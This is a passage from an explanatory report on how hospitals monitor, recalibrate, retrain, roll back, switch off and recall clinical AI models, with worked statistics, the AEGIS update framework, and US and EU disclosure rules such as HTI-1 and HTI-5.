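| Large hospital | 3,000 | 210 | 16 days |
| A tenth of its patients | 300 | 21 | 5 months |
| Small hospital | 200 | 14 | 8 months |
| A tenth of its patients | 20 | 1.4 | 6.5 years |

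A small hospital is very unlikely to detect a fault that affects only a minority of its patients. By the time it had enough cases to detect the fault, both the model and the patients would probably have changed.

These numbers are best-case estimates because they assume the original 80% is exactly known. If the hospital estimated it from an earlier sample of the same size, it would need about 231 patients with the condition in each period. Detecting a smaller drop, from 80% to 75%, would take about 420 patients even with a known baseline. Dolin and colleagues recommend research into ways of choosing which cases to label, so that each label provides more information. PPV takes less work to monitor because clinicians only have to review flagged patients, but it doesn't measure how many cases the model misses.

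### The CUSUM chart

A hospital can use control charts to monitor a measurement as it comes in, without waiting for a full sample. Factories have used these charts for about a century. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when one reading is far from the usual value, typically three standard deviations away. It detects sudden breakdowns well but is slow to detect a small, lasting decline.

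The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. To detect a rise in a measurement $x$, such as the percentage of cases the model misses:

1. Choose a target $\mu_0$, an allowance $k$ for ordinary variation, and a limit $h$. Start with $S_0=0$.
2. After each period, calculate $S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu_0-k)$.
3. If $S_t$ exceeds $h$, raise an alarm. After investigating, restart from zero.

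Suppose a hospital has 25 patients with the condition each month, and its model normally misses 20% of them. Chance alone gives the monthly miss rate a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The hospital sets $k$ to half the standard deviation (4 points) and $h$ to four times the standard deviation (32 points). After the second month, the model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%.

| Month | Cases missed (%) | Missed − 20 − 4 | $S_t$ |
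|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| 8 | 32 | 8 | 36 (alarm) |

The CUSUM alarm comes six months after the drop. A Shewhart chart would have raised no alarm during this period, because no month reached its limit of 44%. A lower $h$ would make the CUSUM alarm come sooner but would also cause more false alarms. With these settings and normally distributed measurements, a false alarm occurs about once in 340 readings on average.

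The Bern pilot used the same settings to follow the difference in BEACON's AUROC between men and women. In early February 2026, the difference for circulatory failure reached 0.311 and the chart's value rose to 0.231, just over its limit of 0.225. It then fell back, and Noori and colleagues think the spike came from small numbers of patients in each 18-day period. The limit was also uncertain, because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods. Over the whole pilot, the AUROC was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men, so the model performed less well for women even though the alarm was brief.

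### Too many alarms

A hospital with several models may run dozens of checks, one for each input, score and patient group. If it runs 50 independent checks a week at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it will average 2.5 false alarms a week, with a 92% chance of at least one in any given week. Analysts, like nurses, can learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each check uses a 0.1% threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week at 5% or less. But stricter checks need more data. In the sensitivity example, the check would need about 263 patients with the condition instead of 109, and a small hospital would wait 19 months instead of 8.

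A milder correction limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the hospital ranks its 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $i$ with $0.05\times i/50$. It finds the last p-value at or below its limit, and raises an alarm for that check and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0021, 0.0032 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Their limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005 for the first five, so four checks raise an alarm, whereas only the first would under the Bonferroni correction.

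Both methods deal with one week's checks, but monitoring goes on indefinitely, so Dolin and colleagues recommend newer procedures. SAFFRON spreads an allowance for errors over an unending series of checks, and e-BH remains valid when the checks are correlated. Correlation is common in hospitals because one change to a laboratory test can set off alarms for every model that uses it.

A hospital without a statistician can wait for the same check to fail two weeks in a row before raising an alarm. If the weeks are independent, this reduces false alarms from an average of 2.5 a week to one every eight weeks, but it delays real alarms by a week. The hospital can also drop checks that nobody would act on. A shift in an input that barely affects the predictions could go into a monthly report, while a missing data feed needs attention the same day.

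### Combining data from several hospitals

Hospitals that use the same model could detect faults sooner by pooling their results. Twenty hospitals the size of the small one above would see 280 patients with the condition each month, enough to detect the drop in sensitivity in under two weeks. Detecting the same drop in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of these patients would take about four months, instead of 6.5 years at one such hospital alone.

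Pooling works best for faults that affect every site, such as a bad update, but it can hide a local fault. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 40% at one of the twenty hospitals, the pooled figure would fall only to 78%, so analysts should also compare individual sites. If accuracy falls everywhere on the same day, they should suspect the vendor's software first, whereas a fall at one hospital suggests a problem with its own data or workflow.

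Such comparisons require hospitals to record the same things in the same way. MedLog would give them a common format. Noori and colleagues propose combining records without patients' names, or using methods that let hospitals share results while the records stay on site. Their four pilots covered different models in different places, so none of them tested this. The hospitals would also have to agree on outcome labels, such as the definition of sepsis.

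## How a deployed system is changed or withdrawn

When monitoring finds a fault, someone has to adjust the system, limit it, replace it or stop using it. The table lists the usual responses, from mildest to strongest, and who can carry out each one.

| Response | What it changes | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the alert threshold | Which scores notify staff | Hospital |
| Recalibrate | The probabilities staff see | Developer, or a hospital that can process scores before displaying them |
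| Restrict use | Which patients or wards the system covers | Hospital |
| Retrain | The model itself | Developer, or the hospital if it built the model |
| Roll back | The version in use | Developer, or a hospital that keeps its own versions |
| Switch off | Whether the hospital uses the system | Hospital |
| Recall | The product at every affected hospital | Developer, usually voluntarily, though the FDA can order it |

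The manufacturer of an imaging device may fix the threshold as part of the authorised product, while some vendors let hospitals fine-tune a model on their own patients' data. Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, argues that a hospital should keep its own record of the version it runs, and that oversight works only if someone has the information and authority to act.

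Retraining the model won't fix every problem with a deployed system. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, 2026) point out that a model can stay accurate while patients stop benefiting, because clinicians have changed their routines and alerts no longer lead to action.

### Changing the threshold or restricting use

Changing the alert threshold takes effect at once and is easy to undo, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing another. Ngwu gives the example of software that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart and sends possible cases for an ultrasound scan. A threshold that suits a referral clinic may overwhelm the scanning service in primary care, where the condition is rarer.

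Suppose the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have a weak heart, it flags 220 of every 1,000 patients for a scan and detects 85 cases, or one for every 2.6 scans. In a practice where 2% do, it flags 164 and detects 17, or one for every 9.6 scans. If a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 95%, the practice needs 63 scans per 1,000 patients instead of 164, but the software misses 6 of the 20 cases instead of 3.

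Restricting a system makes more sense when its errors are concentrated in one set of cases. The University Hospital of Bern, for example, silenced its intensive care model for the first hour after admission. A hospital can also exclude a ward, an age group or a type of scanner. Staff have to know about the exclusion, or they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that an excluded patient is well.

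### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without changing the model. An analyst fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to recent predictions and outcomes:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p')=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(p),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction and $p'$ the corrected one. A logistic regression with $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ as its only input estimates $a$ and $b$. If the model is already well calibrated, $a$ is near 0 and $b$ is near 1. A negative $a$ lowers everyone's predicted risk, and a $b$ below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. When $b$ is 1, the formula multiplies everyone's odds by $e^a$, which is the correction for label shift. The influenza example, in which the odds rose by a factor of 2.25, corresponds to $a=0.81$.

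Suppose a hospital finds that its model is overconfident, and the fit gives $a=-0.8$ and $b=0.7$. For a patient with a predicted risk of 80%, $\operatorname{logit}(0.8)=1.386$. Multiplying by 0.7 and subtracting 0.8 gives 0.170, which corresponds to a risk of 54%. The same calculation changes a predicted risk of 20% to 15%.

When the hospital corrects the system's scores, it has to change the alert threshold at the same time. An old threshold of 60% corresponds to 37% on the corrected scale. If the hospital left the threshold at 60%, the system would alert staff only to patients whose original score was above about 85%, and many patients would lose their alerts.

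As long as $b$ is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't raise the AUROC or find a patient whom the model ranks too low. A hospital could get any set of alerts that recalibration produces by moving the threshold instead. Recalibration helps people who read the score as a probability, such as a doctor who weighs a 54% risk against the side effects of a treatment.

Recalibrating with one pair of numbers also can't correct opposite errors in two groups. In a hospital with equal numbers of men and women, a model might predict a 20% risk for everyone when the true risk is 10% for men and 30% for women. The average prediction is then correct, so recalibration changes nothing. Fitting each group separately would help, but only if each group has enough outcomes. Recalibration also can't fix a label that measures the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness, and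 it is as vulnerable to treatment feedback as retraining is.

*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* notes that developers may struggle to tell whether a repair as small as routine recalibration is maintenance or a modification that needs regulatory review.

A hospital can't recalibrate an AI scribe in this way, since a note has no probability attached. The closest equivalent is to rewrite the scribe's instructions, which may fix one error and introduce another elsewhere in the note.

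### What retraining can break

Retraining is the obvious response when the relation between symptoms and disease has changed, because adjusting the old model's scores cannot supply what it never learned. Many vendors of imaging software keep collecting cases after release, often at the hospitals that use the product, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). These cases are especially useful because they come from the patients the software now serves. The retrained version must still be evaluated and approved before release.

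An updated model may also perform worse on some cases without this showing in its average performance. Guan and colleagues describe *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model trained on new cases loses its ability to handle older ones, such as a rare condition or a particular group of patients. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors on the cases it uses. If those cases don't include a rare disease, training does nothing to prevent changes that ruin the model's ability to detect it.

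An update can make a model much worse at detecting a rare condition while barely changing its overall accuracy. Suppose 50 of 10,000 test scans show a rare fracture, and an update reduces the model's sensitivity for it from 80% to 20%. That adds 30 errors, or 0.3 percentage points, which a slight improvement on common fractures would more than offset. Guan and colleagues list several remedies, such as mixing old cases into the new training data, penalising large changes to the model, and freezing some of its parts. None of these methods guarantees that the model retains everything it learned, so separate tests for rare conditions and patient groups are still necessary.

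An update can also upset the habits of the people who use the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this in experiments outside hospitals. People learn when to trust a model, and a more accurate replacement can make the team perform worse if it fails on cases where the old version was reliable. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility with the old version:

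$$C=\frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

For example, an old model might be right on 900 of 1,000 cases and its replacement on 930. If the replacement corrects 70 of the old errors but makes 40 new ones, it is still right on 860 of the 900 cases the old model got right, a compatibility of about 96%. The 40 new errors are more dangerous than 93% accuracy implies, because staff have had months to learn that the system can handle such cases. A hospital that receives an update should therefore ask which previously correct answers are now wrong, as well as whether accuracy has improved.

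### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Most AI devices are *locked*, meaning their parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden told Newsbeast, a Greek news site, that every improvement to a locked device requires retraining and validation. In the United States, a developer with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can make some of these changes without a new FDA submission.

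The FDA's final guidance, in its August 2025 version, divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the changes the developer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the results a new version must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

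Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding on head scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 90%. The company could release a retrained version that met this condition without making another submission. A version that reached only 88% would fall outside the plan. A version that also detected tumours would fall outside it too, because that would be a new use.

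A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) permits changes but doesn't oblige the developer to make any, so a hospital can't use one to force a repair. Most devices on the FDA's list have no plan. Many of them reached the market before the 2022 law made plans possible. A developer also has to know fairly precisely what it will want to change, which is easier when adapting a device to a new scanner than to a new disease.

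*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of AI governance, calls the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) the standout innovation in the FDA's rules. It rates the agency's power to correct devices as strong, but its monitoring after authorisation as weaker than its review beforehand, partly because the agency relies on manufacturers to report problems. A PCCP doesn't remove that weakness, since the developer usually runs the tests used to decide whether an update is within the plan.

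In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, including what should trigger a reassessment. It set no new requirements. In December, it opened comments on a petition about radiology AI. According to Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, the petition suggests replacing repeated FDA review before updates with ongoing oversight for certain tools. Rad AI sells radiology software, so it has an interest in the outcome. Faster updates would be useful if the ongoing oversight worked, but hospitals and manufacturers don't yet have a reliable system for it.

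### AEGIS

A change plan still needs rules that turn test results into decisions. Researchers at the Karolinska Institutet designed AEGIS, a framework that applies such rules each time a developer retrains a model. The researchers intend it for both the FDA's change plans and the similar provision in the EU's AI Act. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March, describes the design and reports two tests. *npj Digital Medicine* published the framework in October 2026, according to Newsbeast.

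AEGIS keeps a fixed "golden" set of patients for testing, which developers never use for training. It uses each new batch of patients first to test whether conditions have changed, then adds the batch to the training data. After each round, the software gives one of four decisions about the new version. It also assesses the version already in use and can raise a separate alarm about it. The table gives the main rules for the sepsis test.

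| Output | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points lower than in the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
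| Alarm about the version in use | Its sensitivity on new patients is below 65% or clearly lower than on the golden set, or more than 90% of the inputs have shifted |

The separate alarm is the best idea in the design because it distinguishes two cases that a single list of decisions from "approve" to "reject" can't. If a new version is ready while the old one is failing, the hospital has a reason to install the new one quickly. If AEGIS rejects the new version and raises an alarm about the old one, the hospital has no safe version to use.

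In a study of sepsis, Afdideh and colleagues used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital and set aside 4,067 of them as the golden set. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and retrained it ten times.

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 72–75% | 93% | Approve |
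| 6 | Half the patients from a second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with distorted values | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from the first hospital | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues built rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular outputs, so the test shows that the software can reach every decision but does not show that the rules would catch the faults that occur in hospitals. The model also used data from each patient's whole stay, including any time after sepsis began, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well it would warn of sepsis early. The researchers acknowledge both limits and call the study a proof of concept.

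The results also expose problems with the rules. In round 7, AEGIS sent the model for clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the first version's 72.3%. In round 8 the difference was 2.6 points, yet AEGIS approved the model, which seems to break its own limit of 1.5 points. The rules also don't cover a shift in 80% of the inputs, which is too large for conditional approval and too small for an alarm.

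The golden set may be too small to check the 1.5-point limit reliably. If about 9% of its patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, AEGIS estimated sensitivity from roughly 360 patients, which gives a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Testing every version on the same patients cancels out some of this uncertainty but probably not all of it. For smaller samples, Afdideh and colleagues recommend the stricter rule of accepting an update only if the whole confidence interval for the change in performance lies above the permitted loss.

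Round 9 is perhaps the most worrying for a hospital, although AEGIS approved it without reservation. Among 1,000 patients, 88 of them with sepsis, the round 8 model would catch about 61 cases and raise 40 false alerts, while the round 9 model would catch about 73 and raise 131. A ward might welcome catching 12 more cases, but its false alerts would more than triple as soon as the model was replaced. The rules allowed this because they required only that specificity stay above a low minimum. A change plan could prevent it by limiting how much the number of alerts may change between versions.

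In round 10 of the sepsis test, AEGIS rejected the model but kept the corrupted records, because it added every batch to the training data whatever it decided. By then the corrupted records made up about half of the total, and any model trained in round 11 would have learned from them too. A developer that rejects a version because of bad data also has to remove the data.

The second test used a neural network that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is a perfect match. The golden set had 200 patients who had already been treated. AEGIS used only "approve", "reject" and the alarm, because Afdideh and colleagues saw little use for a halfway decision in treatment planning.

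| Rounds | Training scans | Dice on the golden set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 200–400, after treatment | 0.646–0.673 | Reject |
| 3–6 | 600–1,150, after treatment | 0.690–0.726 | Approve (alarms in rounds 3 and 5) |
| 7 | 1,350, with the first scans from before surgery | 0.742 | Approve |
| 8–12 | 1,550–2,401, with more scans from before surgery | 0.698–0.723 | Reject (alarm in round 9) |

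As scans from before surgery accumulated, the Dice coefficient rose to 0.931 on new batches but fell from 0.742 to 0.698 on patients who had already had treatment. This looks like the forgetting that Guan and colleagues describe. A developer that tested each version only on the latest batch would have seen steady progress. AEGIS rejected these versions because they were worse than the one it had last approved, even though all scored above the minimum of 0.676. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, because the results varied widely from patient to patient.

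The tumour test is better evidence than the sepsis test because the change in patients was real. Neither test involved a working hospital. Newsbeast also stresses that AEGIS supports decisions but has no authority to approve anything, so manufacturers and regulators keep their present responsibilities.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

If a fault appears just after an update, the quickest fix is usually to reinstall the previous version. This only works if the developer or hospital has kept the old model together with its thresholds, its recalibration and the software that prepares its inputs. An old model connected to new input software may give wrong scores without showing an error message.

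A hospital may be unable to return an AI scribe to an earlier version if the supplier has retired the old language model. Records of a model's origins can also be incomplete. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) warns that merging several models into one can obscure what each contributed. That would make it harder to find and undo the change that caused a fault.

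Returning to an earlier version can't help if the patients have changed and the software hasn't. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, an earlier version of a sepsis model would have been used on the same patients, who were unlike those it was developed on. Staff may also need a warning when the old version returns, because they may have started to rely on the new one.

### A sepsis model switched off in Michigan

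When the pandemic caused false sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan's hospital, its clinical AI committee decided to turn off the Epic Sepsis Model, according to Finlayson and colleagues. The hospital could do this without the FDA's permission or a repair from Epic.

A higher threshold would have reduced the alerts but not helped the model distinguish bacterial sepsis from a new viral disease. Recalibrating the model would have required outcome data from patients with the new disease, and little was available in April 2020. Switching the model off was therefore reasonable, particularly as later research found that the model had added little to what Michigan's doctors already suspected.

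Finlayson and colleagues mention no replacement, so nurses and doctors presumably went back to recognising sepsis without the alerts. Michigan later helped to test Epic's second version, which was more accurate, though most of its alerts there were still false.

An AI system is harder to switch off once a hospital has reorganised work around it. If software has taken over part of the reading of mammograms, for example, the hospital needs enough radiologists to take that work back. A hospital that plans for this before deployment can realistically withdraw the system.

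### Recalls

A hospital can switch off a faulty product, but this protects only its own patients. A recall covers every affected customer, though it doesn't always remove the product, and for software the developer may send a corrected version or a warning about how to use it. Developers start most recalls, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

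Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched for recalls of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

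The early recalls suggest that review before release misses faults that users soon encounter. The 6% recall rate doesn't measure how many AI devices have a faulty model, though. Some products on the FDA's list are whole scanners with an AI feature, and a recall may concern another part of the machine. The other 94% of devices may have faults that nobody has noticed.

### Why event reports seldom identify a model error

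The FDA learns about many problems from reports of individual events, which it collects in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must also report some events, and clinicians can report voluntarily.

Afdideh and colleagues summarise a review of 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which Babic and colleagues examined 943 adverse event reports. Babic and colleagues judged the reporting system "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness of AI/ML devices". Dataset shift and concept drift don't count as adverse events, so a manufacturer may have nothing to report even as its model slowly gets worse.

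Clinicians would also find it hard to spot a decline from individual cases. If a model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 30 of every 100 patients with the condition instead of 20. Nobody can say which 10 of the 30 are due to the decline, and each looks like the kind of miss staff already expect, so the decline shows up only when someone counts the cases.

Even when someone reports an event, the report often lacks the facts needed to explain it. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices. The researchers thought AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). For another 148 (34%), the report had too little information to tell. A nurse who reports a missed diagnosis usually can't see the model's version, its inputs or its exact score, and the manufacturer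 may not have the patient's record.

The cause may also lie outside the model. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reported events with machine-learning devices and found that 82% involved problems with input data, such as poor images. Only 7% involved the way people used the devices, but those events were about four times as likely to harm a patient. The reports can't establish how common each problem is, because people are more likely to report a visible malfunction than a plausible wrong answer. This reporting system also doesn't cover AI scribes that aren't legally devices.

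Mui (2026) proposes in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that hospitals investigate AI errors themselves, as they have long investigated deaths and complications, in meetings where staff review a case without assigning blame. Reviewers preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the tool did, and classify the event in four steps: the trigger that exposed a weakness, the mechanism that created the risk, the effect on care, and the corrective action. Two clinicians separately applied the scheme to five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. Real cases with missing records would be harder to classify, and no hospital has yet tested whether the reviews prevent further errors. But such a review could at least distinguish a wrong model output from a bad input or a missed alert, which each need a different repair.

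## What the law requires developers and hospitals to disclose and do

Anyone investigating a faulty risk score needs to know what the developer designed it to predict, whose records it was trained on, and how well it performed in tests. Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to give hospitals this information about many predictive tools. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union has passed broader requirements but postponed them for medical devices until August 2028. The United Kingdom relies mostly on its medical device rules.

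### Model cards under HTI-1

The US health IT office, ONC, certifies electronic health record (EHR) software. Developers don't have to seek certification, but healthcare providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments (The National Law Review, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals had a certified EHR (The Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026).

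ONC used this leverage to regulate AI in a January 2024 rule known as HTI-1. The AI duties began on 1 January 2025 (ONC, *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet*, 2023). If certified software came with a predictive tool, the developer had to give users a *model card*, a structured summary of the tool's purpose, data, tests and limits. The card has 31 entries, called *source attributes* in the rule, in nine groups.

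| Part of the card | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what its output means |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool informs or replaces a clinician's decision |
| Cautions | Known risks, and settings or patients the tool doesn't suit |
| Development | How the developer chose the training data, whom they represent, and whether the inputs include features such as race, sex or age |
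| Fairness | Steps to find and reduce bias |
| Outside validation | Who tested the tool on other data, and on which patients |
| Performance | Accuracy and fairness in the developer's test data and in outside data |
| Maintenance | How often someone checks accuracy and fairness, and any results from local patients |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its faults |

A developer with no test results from outside data or from the hospital's own patients had to say so on the card, but the rule didn't require it to run those tests. The developer also didn't have to publish the model's weights, so a nurse with a complete card for Epic's Deterioration Index might still not be able to work out why a patient scored 70.

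HTI-1 also required developers to practise *intervention risk management*. For each predictive tool, they had to analyse the risks (including poor accuracy, unfairness and breaches of privacy), take steps to reduce them, and publish a summary. They had to review this work every year.

### What HTI-1 missed

According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule's definition of a predictive tool covered algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data". It therefore excluded scores whose points a panel of experts had agreed on, although a shorter list of source attributes applied to such scores.

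Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that developers owed the information only for tools supplied as part of certified health IT. An EHR vendor's own sepsis model was covered, but a start-up's usually wasn't, even if nurses saw its alerts on the same screen. Certified software had to give hospitals somewhere to record source attributes for other companies' tools, but those companies didn't have to provide them.

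Most hospitals with predictive AI get at least some models from their EHR vendor, so HTI-1 applied to many risk scores. It applied to far fewer AI scribes and image-reading tools, which mostly come from other companies.

### Whether hospitals used the cards

Nobody seems to have properly measured how much clinicians and administrators use the model cards. ASTP/ONC (2025), which proposes abolishing the cards, says there was no public evidence that any clinician or administrator had ever looked at, saved or changed an entry on one. It also reports developers' view that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them.

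This is weak evidence that the cards went unused. The office published its proposal on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, and no rule required hospitals to publish how often anyone opened a card. The claim about clinicians comes from a letter that the EHR vendors' trade association sent in April 2025, less than four months after the cards were introduced. Vendors bore the cost of the cards, so they had a financial interest in the claim.

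On the other side, the California Department of Justice's comments on the proposal (2026) describe an inquiry it opened in August 2022 into hospitals' decision tools. Many of the hospitals the department questioned relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally could not see how the vendor had built its models. Some had removed race from the data but reported no check on whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began well before HTI-1's duties did, so it suggests that hospitals lacked information, but it is not evidence that the cards supplied it.

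The same letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey may overstate support, because people rarely call transparency unimportant and these respondents had already joined a group that promotes it. Perhaps stronger evidence of support is that 36 health systems took part when the coalition deployed its own model cards.

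### The HTI-5 rule

ONC released its final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The proposal had drawn more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. It keeps the privacy and security criteria, which ONC had proposed to drop.

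From 28 December 2026, the certification programme no longer requires AI cards. Developers do not have to supply source attributes, let users view or change them, or manage the risks of their predictive tools under the programme. Developers of certified software also no longer submit plans for testing it in real-world use, and they report results only for the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

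In arguing for the change, ONC doubted that anyone read the cards and said the benefits it had forecast had not appeared. In 2024 it had estimated that better choices of sepsis model alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. Anyone looking for such savings in the first year was unlikely to detect them, because many hospitals would still have been using models they had chosen before the cards existed, so the failure to find them is little evidence of whether the cards work.

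The office also pointed out that HTI-1 treated similar products differently. An EHR vendor had to disclose its training data, while a technology company with a competing tool did not, and ONC has no authority over companies outside its programme. The complaint is fair, but HTI-5 makes the treatment equal by ending the disclosure requirement for the tools that were subject to it, so hospitals learn nothing more about the others.

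The remaining reasons were cost and the administration's policy of removing barriers to AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports savings of $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year forever at a 7% discount rate. That figure covers the whole rule, so it overstates what the cards cost. The Legal 500 reports that ONC expects developers to invest the savings instead of lowering their prices.

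### Objections from hospitals and California

The American Hospital Association supported much of the proposal but asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, including the cards. The cards were meant to help hospitals, though ONC believed nobody used the information in them. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

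Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, describes the most direct answer to ONC's main argument. Some commenters said the cards' real readers were the staff who buy, approve and oversee AI, not clinicians at the bedside. If so, evidence that nurses ignored the cards does little to support ONC's argument.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also argued in his letter that an agency can't justify a new rule merely by citing the president's executive orders, because US administrative law requires it to give adequate reasons. He said that if hospitals found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. He also thought ONC's standards could influence the whole market, even though some companies were outside the programme, because nearly all hospitals buy certified software.

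ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but went ahead with removing the disclosure requirements. Its next rule, HTI-6, may address AI oversight again, and a draft could appear before the end of 2026. Nobody outside the office knows whether it would restore any of the requirements.

### US duties that remain

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for nondiscrimination law. The FDA's rules still apply to any tool that is legally a medical device. The developer of such a device needs marketing authorisation in most cases, and must supply instructions and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. But many decision tools inside electronic health records fall outside FDA review, and HTI-1 was the main federal source of information about them.

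Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by healthcare providers that receive federal money. Its regulations require hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Vendors had to state on the HTI-1 card whether a model used such features, which gave hospitals much of the information they needed to identify these tools. From 28 December, the certification rules no longer require vendors to disclose this, but the hospitals' duty to identify the tools remains.

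The duty to identify tools by their inputs would also not cover some biased ones. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to a hospital that used the algorithm, but only after someone had noticed the bias.

State laws add duties, most of which concern patients. Texas requires healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. California requires a notice on AI-generated messages about a patient's health unless a licensed clinician has reviewed them. In a letter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta warns that existing state law may prohibit some uses of AI, such as drafting notes that contain misleading information or double-booking patients whom a model predicts will miss their appointments. These laws can deter misuse, but the notices don't give hospitals information about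 how a model performs.

A vendor that chooses to publish accuracy figures can also face legal action if those figures are false. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI developer over claims about its products. The hospital depends on its contract with the vendor for everything else.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply only to *high-risk* systems. An AI system used in care can be high-risk either because it is a medical device that an independent body has to certify or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes triage of emergency patients, decisions by public authorities on who is eligible for healthcare services, and risk assessment for health insurance.

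In the EU, a hospital risk score normally qualifies as a medical device, because the legal definition expressly includes software for prediction and prognosis. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs independent certification. The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for software whose advice a professional can review independently.

The Act divides the work between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer:

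| Duty | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Writes instructions that cover purpose, accuracy, limits and risks | Follows the instructions |
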